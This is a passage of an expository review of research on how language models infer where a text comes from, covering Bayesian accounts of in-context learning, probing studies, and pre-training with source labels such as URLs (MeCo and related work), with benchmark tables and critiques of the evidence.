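Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for real web text, so researchers test the formula on artificial data. Agarwal and colleagues generated sequences from hidden one-to-one pairings of 20 symbols. Each sequence revealed its pairs one at a time, and the model had to predict the partner of each new symbol. The ideal predictor rules out the partners already used and gives the rest equal probability. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings, and training used 100,000, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising them. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, came within about 0.001 bits of the ideal on average with only 2.7 million parameters. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their tasks involve eliminating possibilities and tracking a hidden state, which is narrower than choosing between different kinds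 of source.

Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested that choice more directly in *Learning Source Structure*. They used three families of rules to generate sequences of 64 symbols in which each symbol depends on the one before it. In the first family, each symbol stands for a pair of hidden values that change independently. In the second, each symbol has its own pattern of successors. In the third, the same successors are common after every symbol. Each training sequence came from a randomly chosen family, with no label identifying which one.

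The ideal predictor for this task is the mixture formula with three values of f. After four tokens, two-layer transformers had an expected loss about 0.02 bits above the ideal. With four layers and the same training data, the gap was 0.0052 bits in one run and 0.0025 in another. The networks had evidently learned to weight the three families almost correctly from very little context.

Feder and Urbanke also examined cases where the formula should lead to bad predictions. They trained a transformer only on the family with paired values, then tested it on sequences whose symbols they had shuffled, so that no training source matched. An ideal predictor that assumes the source belongs to the training family never recovers, however long the sequence. In one version of the test, it was still 2.299 bits per token worse after 1,024 tokens than a predictor given the true rules, and the transformer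 was 2.309 bits worse. In another test, the rules changed after 256 tokens without any signal. At token 1,024, the transformer was still using 0.350 extra bits per prediction, close to the 0.345 they had calculated for an ideal predictor that assumes a constant source. Web pages also change source partway through, for instance where an article ends and readers' comments begin.

The agreement is impressive, but the networks were small and trained on invented sources with exact boundaries. Every sequence also had newly drawn rules, so the networks could learn only what a family has in common. A model trained on the web can also learn patterns specific to the larger sites.

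### In-context learning as inference about the source

Researchers first applied the formula to language models to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the examples in its prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In their explanation, the examples are evidence about the type of document. Online biographies often give a name and then a nationality, so the examples make a biography likely, and the model continues the prompt as one.

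Xie and colleagues call the unstated type a latent concept. It plays the same part as the source f in the mixture formula. As the prompt gets longer, the evidence for a wrong concept, relative to the right one, changes as

exp(n × r),

where n is the number of examples and r is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two concepts give to an example. If r stays below zero, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially and the right one soon dominates the sum.

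A prompt full of examples, however, differs from an ordinary document. A real biography doesn't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name, and each jump adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top answer still converges to the best possible one if each example contains more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples help because they contain more natural text per jump. The proof assumes that the model fits its training corpus exactly.

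They tested the idea on a synthetic corpus of about 10 million tokens with five concepts. The models' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. A model trained on only one concept didn't improve with more examples, and a model trained on all five failed on prompts from concepts it had never seen. But rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and the theory doesn't clearly explain such a large effect.

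### Departures from the Bayesian ideal

The most direct challenge is *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which tests for the martingale property. Any Bayesian predictor must have this property when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and predicts the 51st. If it first generates flips 51 to 99 itself and then predicts the 100th, its average prediction over many such attempts should be the same, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin.

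Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. After 50 observed coin flips, most of the models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the ideal, and GPT-3.5 did so under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written as patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

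Long sequences may be a problem partly because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues kept most of their tests short for this reason and still found violations. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) also treats Bayesian behaviour as only approximate in long generation, and its method filters out generated examples that depart from that behaviour.

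The criticism rules out a literal reading of the theory, at least for these models from 2023 or earlier, but it is weaker against the claim that models adjust to the likely source of a text. The martingale test uses data whose order doesn't matter, unlike the words in a document. A model can also fail to keep a consistent estimate of a coin's bias over 100 invented flips and still correctly treat a page as an encyclopedia entry after one sentence. The mixture formula is best read as a description of what training rewards. Models deviate from it, and researchers have measured that deviation precisely only on artificial data.

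### Probes for author, topic and quality

Researchers can use probes to look for source information inside models trained on real text. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, one without labels and others with various labels. They trained probes on the activations at the 100th token, or at the last token of shorter documents.

The authorship test used 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers, with 70% for training the probe and 30% for testing it. Probes on the later layers identified the author with 100% accuracy, and the earlier layers also contained some information about authorship. The topic test used 20,000 documents divided equally among 20 subjects, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The quality test used 15,000 documents divided equally among educational-value scores of 3, 4 and 5.

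Fan and colleagues compared the models at an intermediate layer, where the model trained without labels had the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. Models trained with URLs, or with detailed descriptions of topic and format, did best on authorship. Labels in training apparently make information about the author easier to extract, even though no label named an author. Although the unlabelled model ranked last, it still developed activations that differ with the kind of document, just from predicting ordinary text.

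Another of their experiments supports this. They put the same five new tokens before almost every document, so the tokens carried no information. After training, the model's attention to these tokens, meaning how strongly it drew on them while processing the rest of the text, differed between synthetic documents of high, medium and low quality. It did not separate documents by topic or format. The model had learned a distinction related to quality without any quality labels.

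Only one of the three probes, the authorship test, concerns provenance. The topic and quality labels came from automatic classifiers run on the same documents, so a probe that predicts them shows that the model's activations contain roughly what another program can compute from the words. Journalists often specialise, so the authorship probe could identify a writer by subject matter instead of style. All 13 journalists also wrote for the same newspaper, so the result doesn't show whether the model can distinguish one website from another.

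To check their method, Fan and colleagues ran the topic and quality probes on Qwen2.5, a family of more capable models. A Qwen2.5 model of similar size scored higher than their own model, and one with 7 billion parameters scored higher still. Larger and better-trained models may therefore carry more of this information, although the comparison covers only one other family and doesn't include authorship.

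### Why a successful probe does not show use

A model may not use the information that a probe can extract from its activations. In the two-source example, a probe might correctly give a 53% chance that the text came from the encyclopedia, while the model still assigned the next word a probability of 0.105, the same as with no evidence about the source.

Such a gap has ordinary explanations. A model's activations retain a lot of detail about the words it has read, and those words differ between authors. Fan and colleagues' probes were three-layer neural networks, which can do some of the combining of scattered clues themselves, so the probes' success doesn't mean that the model had already combined the clues into anything like a posterior over sources.

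A large difference in probe accuracy also doesn't always mean a large difference in prediction. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with artificial grammars in which models differed sharply in probe accuracy on short contexts but had almost identical next-token losses, at 0.8867 and 0.8866. The same models did differ in the sentences they generated, so they may still have used the information the probes detected.

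To show that a model uses information about the source, a researcher has to change that information and measure the effect on the output. One method is to keep a document's last sentence fixed, alter the earlier text so that it points to a different source, and check whether the next-word probabilities change according to the mixture formula. However, the earlier words could still affect the prediction directly. A stricter method leaves the text alone and edits the activations along the direction the probe learned. If an edit towards "encyclopedia" makes encyclopedia-like continuations more likely, and random edits of the same size don't, then the model's predictions depend on that direction.

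## Training with source labels and the measured gain

Researchers first placed labels before training documents to control what a model writes. In *CTRL* (2019), Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce trained a model on texts that each followed a control code, a short label for the kind of text. More than five years later, Gao and colleagues tested whether such labels also help a model learn more from the same data, even if nobody supplies a label when using the model. They measured a gain of one percentage point on a set of benchmarks, about as much as the model gained from training on 50% more text. Another group obtained a similar gain with a different method but could not reproduce Gao and colleagues' result.

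### Control codes

An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x. CTRL learns p(x | c), the probability of the text given the code c, one token at a time:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, c).

The code affects every factor, including the first, where an ordinary model has no context at all.

Salesforce's announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters and more than 50 codes. Hugging Face's *CTRL* documentation page puts the training corpus at about 140 gigabytes of text and lists "Links", "Books" and "Wikipedia" among the codes. Some codes were source labels under other names. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traces the "Wikipedia" code to English Wikipedia, and the "Opinion" and "Thought" codes to two Reddit forums, one for debating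 opinions and one for idle observations.

Given a finished text, Bayes' rule can also turn these probabilities into a probability for each code. This calculation finds the source whose writing the text most resembles, which may not be where its facts came from, although Salesforce presented the model as able to predict which part of the training data most influenced a text.

CTRL always needs a code. That suits someone who wants text in a chosen style, but most questions people ask a model have no obvious source. Gao and colleagues wanted the benefit of training with labels without needing them afterwards.

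### How MeCo trains a model

The training method MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown") puts each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. The Wikipedia page on Bill Gates, for instance, starts with "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the text of the page.

The model reads the label but gets no training in predicting it. For a document with T tokens, the loss is

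loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(tokenₜ | label, earlier document tokens),

and the sum covers only the document's own tokens. When Gao and colleagues counted the label's tokens as well, in preliminary experiments, benchmark scores fell slightly. The label still influences what the model learns, because the model can draw on it for every prediction and training rewards it for doing so.

The last 10% of training is the cooldown, in which the model reads ordinary documents without labels. Without this stage, a model trained on labelled text does much worse on unlabelled prompts. The cooldown continues the same training run, keeping both the optimizer state (running averages of past gradients, which help determine each parameter update) and the schedule for the learning rate, which scales those updates. In these experiments, the learning rate rises during the first 5% of training and then falls along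 a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. It is already down to about 12% of the peak when the cooldown starts, so the cooldown makes fairly small changes to the model. The DCLM experiments also used different documents for the cooldown, so that the model wouldn't see any text twice.

The method costs almost nothing, because a web domain adds only a few tokens to a document.

### The main test

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of DCLM, 144 billion with labels and 16 billion without. They compared it with a model trained on the same amount of text without labels. For reference, they also trained two unlabelled models with more resources, one on 240 billion tokens and the other on the top 70% of a pool of 250 billion tokens, as ranked by DCLM's quality classifier.

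The researchers tested each model on ten benchmarks, using five-shot prompts without labels. The unlabelled model averaged 55.7% and the labelled one 56.7%. The unlabelled model trained on 240 billion tokens also averaged 56.7%, and the one with extra data selection averaged 56.0%.

On this measure, labels reduced both the data and the computing needed by a third. The shorter run took 1,536 hours of processor time on H100 chips, and the longer one took 2,304. The saving of a third and the gain of one point are the same result measured in two ways. A model of this size improves slowly by this stage of training, and the extra 80 billion tokens had raised the unlabelled model's average by just one point.

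The comparison with data selection is less informative because DCLM had already been filtered with the same classifier, so a second round of selection had little left to remove. Gao and colleagues claim only that labels can add to selection, not that they generally work better.

### An uneven gain

The results differ a great deal between the ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Unlabelled, 160B tokens | Labelled, 160B tokens | Change | Unlabelled, 240B tokens |
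|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 36.1 | 36.3 | +0.2 | 37.1 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 75.1 | 75.7 | +0.6 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 42.7 | 44.1 | +1.4 | 43.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 64.8 | 63.8 | −1.0 | 64.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 66.7 | 67.3 | +0.6 | 67.7 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts | 46.0 | 51.2 | +5.2 | 49.8 |
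| PIQA | Physical common sense | 74.3 | 73.4 | −0.9 | 74.7 |
| Social IQA | Social situations | 54.2 | 52.6 | −1.6 | 54.9 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 62.0 | 64.2 | +2.2 | 62.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 35.2 | 38.5 | +3.3 | 37.8 |

OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA account for 8.5 of the 10 points gained in total across the ten benchmarks. On the other eight, the labelled model gained only 0.2 points on average. The same two benchmarks also account for most of the improvement from longer training, so the claim that labels are worth 80 billion tokens depends heavily on them too.

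OpenBookQA scores fluctuate at this scale. The unlabelled model's score rose from 43.8% at 16 billion tokens to 50.2% at 48 billion, fell to 44.2% at 128 billion, and ended at 46.0%. Part of the labelled model's 5.2-point advantage may therefore be due to chance fluctuations in the final scores.

Most of the smaller changes are too small to interpret individually. The researchers sampled 1,000 questions per benchmark, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this suggests, but a half-point change on one benchmark still means very little.

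### Larger models and other corpora

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with other model sizes and with two less strictly filtered corpora. The models in the next table were trained on 160 billion tokens, except for the 8-billion-parameter models, which were trained on 80 billion and with a lower learning rate because training had become unstable. The last column leaves out OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA and is calculated from the published scores on the other eight benchmarks.

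| Parameters and corpus | Unlabelled | Labelled | Gain | Gain on the other eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 57.8 | 58.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | +1.1 | +0.3 |

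The labelled model did better in all six comparisons, with or without the two unusual benchmarks. If labels made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 64 times. The table is the paper's best evidence that the effect is real, though its last column suggests that the effect may be smaller than one point.

Gao and colleagues observe that models with more than a billion parameters gained more than the smallest one, but they call the trend noisy. The gain peaks at 1.6 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter models were trained on much less text for their size than the others. These results give no firm basis for predicting the effect in a model a hundred times larger.

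Better filtering raised the average more than twice as much as source labels did. Without labels, replacing C4 with RefinedWeb raised the average by 2.7 points, and replacing RefinedWeb with DCLM raised it by another 2.5. A model trained on RefinedWeb with labels still did worse than one trained on DCLM without them.

The gain was about the same on all three corpora, with no clear trend from the least to the most filtered. If labels helped mainly by separating useful text from junk, as the special token did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, one might expect the largest gain on the least filtered text. However, all three corpora had already been filtered to remove their worst pages.

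Scores improved in all six comparisons on two benchmarks, OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, which both consist of simple science questions. Scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, fell in four of the six. This pattern would make sense if labels mainly helped models retain facts. However, nobody chose these benchmarks in advance to test that idea, and it is easy to find a pattern among ten benchmarks after seeing the results.

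### No improvement in perplexity

The labelled model was no better at predicting text. Its perplexity on held-out documents was 13.3, against 13.2 for the unlabelled model and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens. If labels made all learning faster, the labelled model's perplexity should have moved towards 12.9 as well.

One possible explanation is that labels change which parts of a text the model learns well. Only a small share of the tokens on a web page state facts, so a model could recall more facts without a visible change in its average loss. It could also have become slightly worse at predicting other text. The benchmark gain may also be partly noise, which would make the discrepancy smaller. Gao and colleagues say they don't know how labels improve benchmark scores.

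### How much chance could contribute

The researchers trained only one model per setting because pre-training is expensive. To estimate how much results vary by chance, they took the unlabelled 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and completed the last 10% three times with different documents. The averages were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%. Their standard deviation is 0.1 points, which is small compared with the one-point gain.

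But the three runs shared the first 90% of training, including the starting parameters and the order of the documents. Fully separate runs would probably differ more, so this check gives a lower limit on the noise. The true figure could be several times higher.

Gao and colleagues compared the labelled and unlabelled models at several points in training, giving the labelled model a separate cooldown of 16 billion tokens at each point. The labelled model led by 0.1 to 0.8 points between 32 and 80 billion tokens, and by 1.0 to 1.5 points from 96 billion tokens onwards. The lead lasted too long to be explained by a lucky final checkpoint, although one favourable run could still explain it. Separate runs that used full URLs and topics written by another language model as labels also finished at 56.8% and 56.6%, respectively.

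The gain also depends on whether documents are kept separate during training. Developers usually pack several short documents into one training sequence. In the main experiments, the researchers prevented the model from looking back at earlier, unrelated documents in the same sequence. When they allowed this, the unlabelled model's average fell from 55.7% to 55.0%, while the labelled model's barely changed, from 56.7% to 56.6%. The gain from labels therefore grew from 1.0 to 1.6 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that a label at the start of each document helps the model deal with the unrelated text before it. A developer who already keeps documents separate should expect the smaller gain.

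### Full URLs on educational text

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, published a few months after MeCo, Fan and colleagues tested labels with a different training setup. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, using the full URL as the label. They marked the start and end of each label with two new tokens. When a document was too long for one training sequence, they added the label to each part.

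They also had no cooldown. About 90% of the documents had a URL between the markers, and the other 10% had nothing there. The two kinds were mixed throughout training, so the researchers could test the model without labels at any point. As in MeCo, the loss excluded the label's tokens.

The unlabelled model averaged 46.7% on nine benchmarks with five-shot prompts. The model trained with URLs averaged 47.8% without URLs in the test prompts. A third model, trained with the markers but nothing between them, also averaged 46.7%, so the markers themselves gave no benefit.

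The improvement was more even than in Gao and colleagues' main test. All nine scores rose, and the gains ranged from 0.2 points on two benchmarks to 3.1 points on ARC-Easy. But the improvement almost disappeared when the prompts contained no worked examples.

Fan and colleagues also compared the models during training. After 60 billion tokens, the model trained with URLs had reached the average that the unlabelled model reached after 100 billion, using 40% fewer tokens. This figure is imprecise because benchmark averages rise slowly and irregularly at this stage, so a small change in either model's score can shift the point where the averages match by tens of billions of tokens. In Gao and colleagues' unlabelled run, for example, the average was 54.0% at both 80 and 96 billion tokens. However, the model trained with URLs was only partway through its learning-rate schedule at 60 billion tokens.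 Models usually improve as the rate falls, so a run planned to end at that point might have done better.

In the follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues trained the model with URLs three times from different random seeds, and the mean score was 47.7%. They repeated only the settings that had beaten the unlabelled model. The unlabelled model's score still appears to come from one run, since its results on all nine benchmarks are identical to those in the first paper. The repeated runs make luck in the labelled runs an unlikely explanation for the gain, but it is unclear how typical the baseline score is.

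Both papers found that training loss fell faster with full URLs, but this result isn't comparable with the flat perplexity in MeCo, because Fan and colleagues measured loss on the training text while the model could see the URL. They attribute the faster fall to copying words from the URL. Among the settings that improved benchmark scores, they found no clear relation between training loss and the size of the improvement, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues saw. They also saw larger loss spikes in the unlabelled run than in the labelled ones, so labels may make training more stable.

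### The failed reproduction

Fan and colleagues also trained a model with MeCo's two stages, and it averaged 46.7%, the same as their unlabelled model. They offer three possible reasons: a different dataset, a different model, and different software for running the benchmarks. The two experiments differ in many details:

| | Gao and colleagues, main test | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 billion | 1.5 billion |
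| Layers | 24 | 16 |
| Corpus | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
| Training tokens | 160 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per training step | 4 million | 2.06 million |
| Peak learning rate | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Benchmarks | 10 | 9 |
| Testing software | OLMES | LM-Eval-Harness |

The dataset can't be the whole explanation. Fan and colleagues' own recipe worked on FineWeb-Edu, so labels can help with that corpus even if its educational sources differ from one another less than those in DCLM.

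The benchmarks explain much more of the disagreement. Both groups used eight of the same benchmarks. Fan and colleagues also used LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, but they left out OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, which together produced most of the gain in Gao and colleagues' main test. On the eight shared benchmarks, Gao and colleagues' labelled model gained 0.2 points and Fan and colleagues' reproduction lost 0.1, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The reproduction therefore conflicts much more with the headline gain of one point than with Gao and colleagues' results on the shared benchmarks.

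Scores also depend on the testing software. OLMES uses hand-picked examples in its prompts. It tests each question both as multiple choice and as text to complete, and counts whichever format gives the better score. On HellaSwag, the two groups' unlabelled models scored 66.7% and 41.9%, though they are nearly the same size. Most of this gap probably comes from the scoring method, so the groups' averages of 56.7% and 47.8% don't show which model is better. Only differences within each study are informative, and even these depend on the choice of benchmarks.

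Training length may have played a part. Gao and colleagues' labelled model had only a small lead until about 80 billion tokens, and Fan and colleagues stopped training at 100 billion.

The lower learning rate is another possible explanation. Fan and colleagues' peak rate was a tenth of the one in the main MeCo test, so the adjustments during their cooldown were also much smaller, and their model may not have adapted fully to text without labels. Gao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model is some evidence against this explanation, because it also trained with a low peak rate, 0.0005, and still gained 0.6 points on the ten benchmarks.

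It is harder to explain why Fan and colleagues' own recipe did so well. It gained 1.3 points on the eight shared benchmarks, more than MeCo did in any of Gao and colleagues' six comparisons. If the reproduction used full URLs, it differed from the successful run mainly in the order of labelled and unlabelled text, and the cooldown must have worked badly in that setting. If it used web domains, as Gao and colleagues did, the shorter label could explain part of the gap. In *Beyond URLs*, a model trained with web domains alone averaged 47.2%, about halfway between the unlabelled model and the one with full URLs. Gao and colleagues' tests are evidence against both explanations, since full URLs did no better than domains and mixing labelled and unlabelled text did slightly worse than a cooldown.

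Two groups found that models of about 1.5 billion parameters learn somewhat more from the same text when it is labeled with its source, with gains of up to about one point in average benchmark scores. These results don't show which training method is best, and the reported savings of 33% and 40% apply to particular benchmarks at one stage of training.

### Labels in a large production model

At least one developer, the Chinese company StepFun, has used labels at a much larger scale. Its open model, described in the technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion of them for each token. StepFun pre-trained it on about 17.6 trillion tokens, 110 times as many as in the main MeCo test.

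StepFun placed a readable line of metadata before each training example, giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. In its report, StepFun justifies the method with earlier research and argues that this information makes the next token easier to predict.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, StepFun at first trained the model to predict the label as well as the text. For a label M and a text x, the loss in this phase was

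−log p(M) − log p(x | M).

The first term trains the model to predict the label with no preceding context. The second trains it to predict the text given the label, which is metadata conditioning as in MeCo. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun dropped the first term but kept the labels in place. The team hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the labels, so the rest of training could focus entirely on predicting the text.

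The report's account of the labels doesn't compare the model with one trained without them, or compare the two versions of the loss. The detailed comparisons of pre-training designs in its appendix concern the model's attention mechanism. The model did well on some knowledge tests. Before post-training, it scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, beating a DeepSeek model with about three times as many parameters. But StepFun also built its own web crawler and changed many other parts of the process, so this result doesn't show how much the labels contributed. The model does show that labels are practical in a training run of this size, and that StepFun considered them worth including.

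### Other models trained with labels in 2026

*MAPLE* (2026) describes the kind of controlled comparison that *Step 3.5 Flash* lacks, though on a much smaller scale. The researchers wanted models to answer questions in a way that suits the user's region. They trained on a corpus of news articles that records each article's URL and country. The labelled versions put the URL, country and continent before the headline, and the unlabelled versions omit them. The data, model design, optimizer and tokenizer are otherwise the same, so any difference in behaviour must come from the labels or from chance.

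The project trained 33 models with 500 million or 1 billion parameters, and two more with 3 billion. Some were trained on news from a single continent and others on the whole corpus. The researchers distinguished whether a model had labels in training from whether it gets one when answering. A model trained without labels may still respond to a country name in its prompt, because the name is an ordinary word with a meaning. Without testing that case, one could mistake this response for an effect of training with labels.

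MeCo puts the label at the start of the document as ordinary text, so anyone who writes a prompt can imitate it. *Steerable by Design* instead gives the model its labels through a separate encoder. The part of the model that processes the text can read from this encoder but not write to it. Each label is a set of features describing the text to come. The researchers obtained these features with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. When nobody supplies a label, the model predicts the features itself and conditions on its prediction.

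## What information a label must carry

A web domain such as "en.wikipedia.org" names a site that other pages discuss, groups a page with thousands of others in the same style, and has an ending that suggests a non-profit organisation. To find out which of this information a model needs, Gao and colleagues kept their two-stage training method and replaced the domain with other labels.

### Replacing the web domain

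Apart from the labels, each version matched the main MeCo test. One version used the full URL. Another replaced each domain with its own fixed random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". A third used short phrases like "gaming forum" or "technology leader biography", which the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote after reading the start of each document. A fourth kept only the domain's ending, such as "org". The last two kept the most common domains and labelled every other document "unknown".

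The table shows average scores on unlabelled five-shot prompts. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks that account for most of the gain in the main MeCo test.

| Label | Average on ten benchmarks | Gain over no label | Gain on the other eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | | |
| Web domain | 56.7 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
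| Full URL | 56.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Generated topic phrase | 56.6 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Domain ending only | 56.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Top 0.2% of domains only | 56.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Top 2% of domains only | 56.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 |

The random strings worked as well as the real domains. A random string has no meaning before training, so the model can't draw on anything it has learned elsewhere about Wikipedia or about addresses that end in "edu". The string shows only which documents come from the same site. The model has to learn from the documents themselves that a string goes with short definitions or angry comments. Gao and colleagues conclude that a label only needs to group documents together. The special token in Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment had no built-in meaning either.

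To support this conclusion, the comparison would also need a control model trained with the same strings shuffled at random among the documents. The strings would look the same but no longer show which documents belong together. If that model also averaged 56.7%, grouping couldn't be the explanation.

The topic phrases suggest that documents don't have to be grouped by website. But the instructions for writing the phrases called for a document's genre or source as well as its topic, so a phrase like "gaming forum" still partly indicates where the document came from. Generating the phrases took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as training the model, and Gao and colleagues used them only for analysis.

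The other differences in the table are harder to interpret because each score comes from a single run, and fully separate runs could differ by 0.3 or 0.4 points by chance.

The evidence that labels for rare sites help is weak. Gao and colleagues infer that they do because labelling only the common sites gave a smaller gain. But labelling the top 2% of domains, which covers 65% of the documents, did no better than labelling the top 0.2%, which covers 42%. On the eight benchmarks in the last column, the model with the fewest labelled documents did best. There is also reason to doubt that random strings could help with rare sites, because a string that appears on only one document doesn't connect it to any other.

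### Coarse and fine labels

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues found that full URLs helped but quality scores and topics did not. Their quality label was FineWeb-Edu's score for educational value, rounded to 3, 4 or 5. Their topic label combined the 24 topics and 24 formats from *Organize the Web*, giving 576 possible labels. With five-shot prompts, the models trained with these labels averaged 46.6% and 46.7%, compared with 46.7% for the unlabelled model.

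This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result for topic phrases. The follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, suggests that the difference lies in granularity, or how finely a label divides the corpus. Fan and colleagues made both labels finer by keeping one decimal place of the quality score and prompting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a free-form description of each document's topic and format, such as "quantum physics, research paper". They also tried placing the labels after the text.

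| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | |
| Empty markers | 46.7 | |
| Full URL | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five meaningless tokens | 47.1 | |

When placed before the text, both fine-grained labels beat their coarse versions by about 0.7 points. The model with the fine-grained quality score and the model with URLs both reached the unlabelled model's final average after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The model with freely worded labels needed 80 billion. Two groups have now found a gain from open-ended topic descriptions, which makes that result more credible than either experiment alone would.

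However, granularity must mean more than the number of groups. Quality scores kept to one decimal place divide the corpus into about 30 levels, far fewer than the 576 combinations of topic and format, which gave no gain. One possible reason is that a document's opening lines usually let the model infer its topic and format, so labeling them adds little, while an exact quality score depends on the whole page and is harder to guess early. Fan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

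The coarse and fine topic labels also differ in how they were produced. Small classifiers assigned the coarse labels from a fixed list, while an 8-billion-parameter language model generated the fine ones as free-form descriptions. The fine labels may therefore be more accurate, and may contain words from the document. A cleaner test of granularity would merge the fine labels into progressively larger groups.

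Much of the advantage of fine labels comes from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA. The unlabelled model scored 45.1% on it, the models with coarse quality and topic labels scored 41.0% and 42.6%, and those with fine labels scored 45.4% and 46.0%. Without this benchmark, the coarse labels improve on the unlabelled model by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and the advantage of fine labels over coarse ones shrinks from 0.7 points to about 0.3. Nobody had a reason to exclude CommonsenseQA in advance, so these figures don't replace the published averages, but they suggest that coarse labels may be slightly useful.

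Repeating only the settings that beat the unlabelled model also adds some bias. If a coarse label did badly by chance in its only run, no later run could correct the result.

### Which part of a URL helps

A full URL consists of a prefix such as "https://", a domain that names the site, and a path that identifies the page. The path often contains words from the title, so it tends to indicate the topic, while the domain is more informative about format and quality.

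Fan and colleagues measured how much attention their model gave to each part of the label on 100 documents from FineWeb-Edu. A large share went to the prefix, which is nearly the same for every page and carries no information about the page's content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Attention weights must add up to one, so when part of the network isn't using the earlier text, its weight still has to go somewhere, and a token that is always present at the start is a convenient place.

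Training with the prefix alone didn't improve on the unlabelled model at all, which suggests that attention didn't show which part of the URL was useful. The domain alone gave about half of the full URL's gain, and the path alone also did less well than the full URL, so domain and path each seem to contribute something in these experiments. However, Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between domains and full URLs in their average over ten benchmarks, so the value of the path is uncertain.

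The path had a much clearer effect on training loss, which fell almost as fast with the path alone as with the full URL. This fits Fan and colleagues' explanation that the model copies words from the URL. If the path contains the words "common causes of dizziness", the model can predict those words in the title without having learned anything about medicine. In one sentence, Fan and colleagues attribute the faster fall to the prefix, but their appendix and their explanation both suggest that it came from the path.

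### Combining labels

If URLs and quality scores both help, one might expect them to help more together. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, every combination did worse than the URL alone:

| Label before the text | Five-shot average |
|---|---|
| Full URL | 47.8 |
| URL and coarse topic | 46.7 |
| URL and coarse quality score | 46.1 |
| URL, coarse topic and coarse quality score | 46.0 |

The extra labels also didn't reduce training loss below what the URL alone achieved. This is some evidence that length alone doesn't explain why URLs help.

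Fan and colleagues suggest that the labels conflict, because the groups a model forms from URLs may not match the groups someone else defined. The follow-up used the fine quality score, which works well by itself, and still found no added benefit from combining labels. The model with both labels learned faster at first but ended close to the unlabelled model. Putting the URL before the text and the coarse quality score after it also did no better than the URL alone.

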